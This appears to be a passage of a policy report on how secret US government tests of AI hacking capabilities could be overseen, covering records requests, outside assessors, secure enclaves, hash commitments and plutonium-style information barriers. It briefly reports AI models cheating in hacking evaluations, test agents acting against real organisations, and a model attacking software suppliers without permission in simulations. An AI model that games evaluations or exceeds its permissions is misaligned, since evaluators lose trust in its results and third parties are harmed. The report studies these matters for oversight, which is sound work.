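An agency can reveal even less by refusing to confirm or deny that records exist. Lawyers call this a "Glomar response", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the agency would not say whether it had any. Courts allow this response if the existence of the records is itself exempt from disclosure. They have rejected it where officials had already publicly acknowledged the matter, as in a 2013 case about the CIA's interest in drone strikes.

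Agencies also use the response for less dramatic subjects. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI’s Stonewalling over Payments* (2026) describes a case in which the FBI would neither confirm nor deny having records of payments to social media companies. The group, which is suing the bureau, argues that the FBI had acknowledged for years that it reimbursed such companies for the cost of answering legal demands.

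The White House had announced its framework, so it could not plausibly have given a Glomar response about it, refusing to confirm or deny that records exist. But the NSA would very probably give one to someone who asked for records of test results passed to Cyber Command. A 1959 law specific to the NSA also lets it withhold almost anything about its activities, classified or not. Records requests therefore work best for finding out the rules of a test and hardly help in finding out how its results are used.

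### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

The NSA's director both sets the threshold and, on the usual reading of the order, applies it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 40. A model solves 45, but a bug in the scoring program rejects ten of its correct solutions. The model scores 35 and is not designated, and no outsider can rerun the test.

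Many regulators, like the NSA, both write standards and apply them. But Hickok points out that, unlike the NSA, officials who approve drugs or test cars generally work from published criteria and leave records that courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually examine.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that do long-term technical work for the government. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by MITRE. The centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. They would examine the evaluation, but cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.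 Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

She concedes that another layer would take time and money, but thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon. Time could be the harder problem, because the government has at most 30 days with a model before the trusted partners get it. A ten-day assessment would use up a third of that period unless the assessors worked alongside the NSA. They could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark once, before any model is tested on it, and then re-marking a sample of results.

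The proposal addresses assessors' dependence on developers better than their dependence on the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, pay them and renew their contracts, so an assessor who embarrassed the NSA might worry about the next contract. Private firms that evaluate AI companies face a similar problem, since the companies can limit their access or do without them, as the Associated Press observes. The Skipjack reviewers did honest work, but they could examine only what the government offered them.

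Even MITRE's distance from developers is not guaranteed. It has been leading Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future military technology whose co-leaders include Elon Musk, the head of xAI. On 23 November a judge ordered everyone involved to preserve their records. She called the project's committee "entirely opaque" and questioned whether existing arrangements protected the documents MITRE held, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Nothing suggests that Musk has influenced MITRE's technical judgements, but a rival of xAI could reasonably object to MITRE assessing its model.

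The Pentagon's treatment of its own weapons testers is a more direct warning. Congress created an independent testing office in 1983 because the armed services were judging weapons they wanted to buy. Defense Secretary Hegseth has cut its staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. In 2026 the office moved its reports behind a Defense Department login, despite a legal duty to publish the annual ones (Air Force Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). An official explained that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. That risk is real, but it would more readily justify removing certain details than removing the whole archive.

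Congress could better protect assessors of AI tests by paying them through a separate budget and requiring them to send their findings to its committees and the NSA at the same time. A sponsor outside the Defense Department would also help. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, suggested a research centre under the Commerce Department to measure and evaluate models. The assessors would also need the right to choose which results they check, because if the NSA picked the sample, it could leave out a test that somebody had passed on to Cyber Command.

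## What can be disclosed or proved while the test stays secret

Cleared overseers can examine a secret test, but the public still has to trust them. The public has to take less on trust if the government publishes part of what it knows, or uses a technical method that proves one fact about the test without revealing the rest. The American and British testing institutes have tested some of the same models but made very different choices about publishing.

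### What the two institutes publish

CAISI, the American civilian centre, used to publish a good deal. In late 2024, under its earlier name, it released joint results with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to AISI's list of publications. On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, giving scores on nine benchmarks and naming the American models it used for comparison. On a set of difficult hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek's model 32%, though CAISI noted that it had estimated the second figure from only some of the tasks. It did not release the tasks in PortBench, a software test it had built.

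The next month officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. CAISI kept testing internally, according to the *Wall Street Journal* story that Hindustan Times carried. Some officials resented the change because they thought Trump's executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The halt was only partial. On 23 July the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators also asked the models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, whereas the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The assessment does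 not name those American models and gives only their averages, although the evaluators had switched off safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre, by then renamed CAISSI. Yet in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Both can be true if officials stopped the centre's own reports but allowed work with a partner, though no public rule confirms this.

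Representative Ro Khanna complained about a narrower gap, the lack of published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to test for both and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, citing press reports that CAISI no longer published them, and asked why officials had blocked its assessments. The May report on DeepSeek already had no censorship results, so this omission seems to have begun before the halt.

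Britain's institute has kept publishing test results that name American models. While Claude Mythos Preview was unavailable to the public, the institute reported that it was much better than earlier models at attacks with many steps. On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. According to The Next Web, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

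AISI also publishes findings that embarrass it. It disclosed that its own test agents had acted against real people and organisations, and in October it analysed why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done so. In July it announced that it had found models cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Other testers need to know this because cheating can inflate a model's score.

| | CAISI until May 2026 | CAISI since June 2026 | Britain's institute |
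|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Named, with scores | Kimi K3, in a joint report | Named, in its own reports and the joint one |
| American models | Named, with scores | Unnamed averages in the text of the joint report | Named, including Mythos Preview and Astra |
| Methods | Benchmarks, computing budgets and statistics | Described in the joint report | Described in many reports; some tools free to download |
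| Test questions | Some withheld | Some withheld | Some withheld |

Developers can also publish what government testers find. Transformer pointed out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This shows how little of CAISI's work reaches the public, but it is poor evidence of how good its testers are, because the companies may have fixed weaknesses CAISI found and not credited it.

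The comparison makes Britain look somewhat better than it should, because AISI is a civilian institute and there is no public record of what GCHQ tests in secret. But AISI does publish despite its closeness to the intelligence services. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as its interim director.

### The case for silence

The Pentagon gave the best statement of the security argument for secrecy when it withheld its weapons testers' reports for fear that adversaries would use AI to piece together American weaknesses from them. A foreign analyst could do the same with reports on AI tests. One report might mention that models are good at attacking browsers, and another that they quickly broke into a certain kind of network. After 20 such reports, the analyst might have a fair idea of which American systems to attack first.

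Published results can also help a rival developer. Moonshot now knows that its model failed at the most serious kind of browser attack and that the best American models often succeed. It could have discovered its model's failure on its own, because Carnegie Mellon University has published that benchmark, but the score on the simulated network would have been harder to get.

The argument for secrecy weakens once the information is public. The Pentagon also hid reports that had been public for years, according to Military Times, and a competent foreign intelligence service would have copied them long before. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the annual reports help get serious faults fixed before those faults injure or kill soldiers. American silence about what Astra can do similarly protects little after the British published their findings, though it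 still protects the American tests themselves and whatever they showed about American networks.

### From the least to the most revealing

A government can release some information about a test while keeping the rest secret. The table lists seven things it could release, roughly in order of how much they would help an adversary.

| What the government releases | What an adversary learns | What the public can check | Public for the classified US benchmark? |
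|---|---|---|---|
| That the programme exists | That the government takes the danger seriously | Whom to question about it | Yes |
| Its legal basis and the permitted uses of results | Which agencies may use the results | Whether the rules fit the government's promises | Legal basis yes, permitted uses no |
| The number of tests | How busy the testers are | Whether testing keeps up with new models | No |
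| Pass or fail for each model | Roughly where the threshold lies | Whether officials treat similar models alike | No |
| Summaries of results | What the models do well and badly | Whether other testers find the same | No |
| Methods | Which skills count, and how to make a model score low | Whether the test is sound | No |
| Test items | The questions, and possibly a working attack | The result itself, by repeating the test | No |

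The first two rows reveal hardly anything about models or networks. Knowing that Cyber Command may not use test results would help an adversary very little, but it is what a developer most needs to know when deciding whether to hand over a model. The permitted uses are also the only item in the table that bears directly on a promise of peaceful use. Even if a government published every test question, people would be no surer what its agencies do with the answers.

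A count is useful only if there is something to compare it with, and the government's yearly count of disclosed software flaws has no such comparison. If an agency announced that it had tested 12 models in a year, outsiders could compare that with the number of frontier models released. Monthly counts would be riskier because a sudden rise might reveal that the agency had obtained a new model.

Publishing enough pass-or-fail results could reveal roughly where the secret threshold lies. Suppose the government announced that Kimi K3 had crossed the threshold and that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had not. (This example is hypothetical, since the White House has excluded open-weight models from its framework.) Kimi K3 scored 32% on the public browser benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. An outsider could guess that the threshold corresponds to a score between those two, and each further announcement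 would narrow the range. The guess would be rough, because the secret test may measure other skills. Officials could reveal less by announcing results only for models well above or below the threshold, but the public would then learn nothing about the close cases, where favouritism is easiest.

Summaries can reveal a model's ability without revealing a single task. CAISI's statistical method treats models as students taking an exam. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, its chance of solving the task is

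1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the results, then publishes each model's ability as a score that nobody could use to reconstruct a question. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so GPT-5.5, with 1,260 points, had more than ten times the odds of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 800, on any given task.

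Published summaries also let testers correct companies and one another. DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American models that were about two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The British institute tested only hacking and found DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. The difference may arise because CAISI's figure combines hacking with science, mathematics and other skills. Because both results are public, readers can at least see the disagreement and ask about it.

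Scale's DualChem benchmark shows how much a tester can release while keeping the questions secret. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale disclosed the number of questions (600), the subjects they cover and the results for roughly 30 frontier models. The models got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that the answer could serve a harmful purpose. Policymakers can act on these results without seeing the questions, which Scale withholds so that developers cannot train on them.

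### A classified list behind a usable tool

Officials can also release something made with secret knowledge. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The two wanted to stop people from using Claude to help build a bomb, but Anthropic's engineers could not read the weapons secrets they needed to know which questions were dangerous.

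The agency's experts spent about a year testing Claude models for nuclear risks. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish work on a weapon from ordinary talk about reactors, medicine or policy. They kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's technical staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that reads a conversation and labels it harmless or worrying.

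The partners tested the classifier on hundreds of invented conversations, so Anthropic did not have to show officials its users' messages. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

A classifier that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many in use. If the test had included 100 harmless conversations, the true rate of false alarms could still have been as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a million conversations about nuclear power, that would be 30,000 false alarms. Once the classifier was in use, it flagged some harmless conversations when news from the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. Anthropic identified these as harmless by reviewing related conversations together. The classifier also caught members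 of Anthropic's testing team, who did not know it was running.

Each stage held less secret detail than the one before, from the experts' knowledge to the list, the classifier and finally its label. Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Some information could still leak, because someone who can send the classifier thousands of questions may work out what triggers it. Outsiders can't rerun the test, so they have to rely on the partners' figures. With the NSA's help, a company could build a similar filter for hacking requests without anyone publishing the classified benchmark.

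### Secure enclaves

When an agency tests a company's model, the company does not want to hand over the weights, and the agency does not want to hand over the questions. They can instead load both into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it.

Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a trial by OpenMined, a non-profit group that develops such tools, with Anthropic and Britain's institute. It worked in five steps:

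1. The institute wrote the program that would put its questions to the model. Anthropic could read this program but not the questions.
2. Both sides approved the program.
3. Anthropic loaded the model into the enclave, and the institute loaded the questions.
4. The enclave ran the test and produced a certificate proving that it had run only the approved program.
5. The results came out, and each side received only what they had agreed.

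The test took less than two hours once the model and the questions were in place. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the questions came from a public biology collection. The trial therefore showed that the procedure works, but no secrets were at risk. Beers and Toner think that the basic research problems are solved and that frontier models will need "significant engineering work". CAISI began working with OpenMined in 2026.

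A hacking test would be harder to run this way than a quiz. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, the model had to deal with about 20 machines and could process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Everything the model interacted with would have to be inside the protected area. Good testers also keep changing their instructions to get the most out of a model, and the company would have to approve every change.

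Both sides must also trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from the leading manufacturers' enclaves using physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. An intelligence agency that keeps the server in its own building could carry out such an attack. The company would be safer if it or a neutral host kept the server, but the agency's test questions might then be exposed.

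If those problems can be solved, enclaves would be most useful for testing reduced-safeguard models. A company that sends such a model to the NSA must rely on a written promise that nobody will copy it or use it for something else. If the model never leaves the enclave, the agency gets its test results but has no copy to keep. That would be far more reliable than a contract, at least for protecting the model itself.

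### Hash commitments

A hash function turns any document into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the document from its code or to find two documents with the same code. An agency can therefore publish a document's code long before it publishes the document, and readers can later check that the document has not changed.

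Suppose the NSA wants to be able to prove later that it did not move its threshold to help or hurt a particular company.

1. On 1 March it writes, "A model is covered if it solves at least 40 of the 100 tasks in version 3", and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the text through SHA-256, a widely used public hash function, and publishes the resulting 64-character code in the Federal Register.
3. In April it tests a model, which solves 45 tasks, and designates it as covered.
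4. Two years later, when version 3 is out of use, it publishes the sentence and the random number. Anyone can run them through SHA-256 and compare the codes.

If officials had secretly raised the threshold to 46 so that the model would not reach it, the text they used would not match the code from March. Without the random number, an outsider who guessed the wording could quickly find the threshold by trying every value from 0 to 100 until one matched the code.

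The agency could still cheat by publishing 101 codes, one for each possible threshold, and later revealing whichever suited it. It should therefore publish one numbered code for each version of the test, along with the date on which it will reveal the text. Everyone would then notice if the agency refused to reveal the text. The method can show that officials chose the threshold of 40 before they saw the result, but not that 40 was a sensible choice.

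In May, CAISI could have used a hash to support a claim in its DeepSeek report. CAISI says there that it "pre-committed" to its set of benchmarks and did not select them by their results. The choice of benchmarks matters because DeepSeek looked much better on the ones it had chosen itself. CAISI's claim may well be true, but it offered no proof. If it had published a hash of its list before testing, readers could have checked the claim.

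An agency could also commit to each task and its mark separately, then let outsiders choose a few for it to reveal after the test is retired. Suppose that the scoring program had wrongly rejected ten correct solutions out of 100. If outsiders picked ten tasks at random, the chance that all ten had correct marks would be

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33

They would find at least one mistake about two times in three, and the agency would keep 90 of its questions secret.

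### Information barriers

Nuclear scientists worked on a similar problem with plutonium. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments had more plutonium than their weapons programmes needed, and they wanted to show that they had permanently removed some of it from military use. Much of it was still in the form of weapon parts, whose shape and exact mass were secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbade the two governments to help other countries make bombs, so they could not let international inspectors examine the parts directly.

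The scientists' answer was an information barrier. Staff put the sealed container into a shielded chamber with radiation detectors, and a computer inside the shielding analyses the measurements. Inspectors outside see only a green or red light for each agreed question:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is it weapon-grade, with no more than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239?
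- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

The detectors use gamma rays to measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, and neutrons, which come mainly from the plutonium-240, to measure the mass of plutonium-240. If they find 240 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, the container holds 240 / 0.06 = 4,000 grams of plutonium-239, and the two together weigh about 4.2 kg. If the agreed minimum is 2 kg, all three lights turn green. The machine erases the figures of 240 grams, 0.06 and 4.2 kg without revealing them.

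The host worries that the machine might record or transmit secrets, and the inspectors worry that somebody has wired its lights to show green whatever is in the container. The two sides can test it on plutonium samples that are not secret. They can also build several identical machines and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which one to take apart. Only the host may open a machine that has measured a secret object, since traces of the measurement could remain in it.

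In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian specialists such a system measuring a real weapon part. The three parties drafted a model agreement for inspections, then ended the initiative in 2002. Neither government put its material under that agreement. The engineering had gone fairly well, but the political support the initiative needed from both governments had weakened.

An inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see too much. An information barrier can ease this trade-off. It hides more than the covers that a host puts over equipment during a chemical inspection, because the inspectors never see the object at all. For AI, an enclave could serve as the barrier by running a secret test and reporting only whether the model passed. It could also calculate a hash of the model's weights. If the company later ran its public service from an enclave too, an outsider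 could check whether the model on sale was the one the government had tested.

No measurement distinguishes a peaceful model from a military one, so an information barrier for AI could show what a model can do but not what anyone intends to do with it.

### Undeclared tests and later use

The enclave's certificate covers only the programs that ran in that enclave, the published hash covers only the document that was hashed, and the green lights apply only to the container in the chamber. None of the three can prove that an agency has no second test elsewhere. The NSA could run an agreed hacking test with valid certificates, then an hour later use a purchased copy of the same model to look for flaws in a foreign ministry's network.

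While a model is unreleased, a company can partly prevent an agency from testing it in private. If the only copies are in enclaves that the company helps to control, the company can count every run, and the agency has no other copy to test. This protection ends when the company sells the agency access to the model or publishes the weights.

The later use of results is even harder to control, but a method from another OpenMined project could provide a partial check. The French video company Dailymotion let outside researchers study its recommendation system without seeing its data. The researchers wrote their program using made-up data, and the company approved it and ran it on the real records. The researchers received only the result, which was that the system did not especially favour suggestive videos. An overseer could use the same method to find out how many people outside an intelligence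 agency's testing office had opened a file of test results, without seeing the file or their names.

In OpenMined's arrangements so far, the data owner has been able to refuse any question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could make companies answer important ones, and Congress could require the same of agencies. The overseer would also need some assurance that the log was complete. Even a complete log records only who opened the file, so it would not show whether an analyst who had read it later described the flaw to a colleague at Cyber Command.
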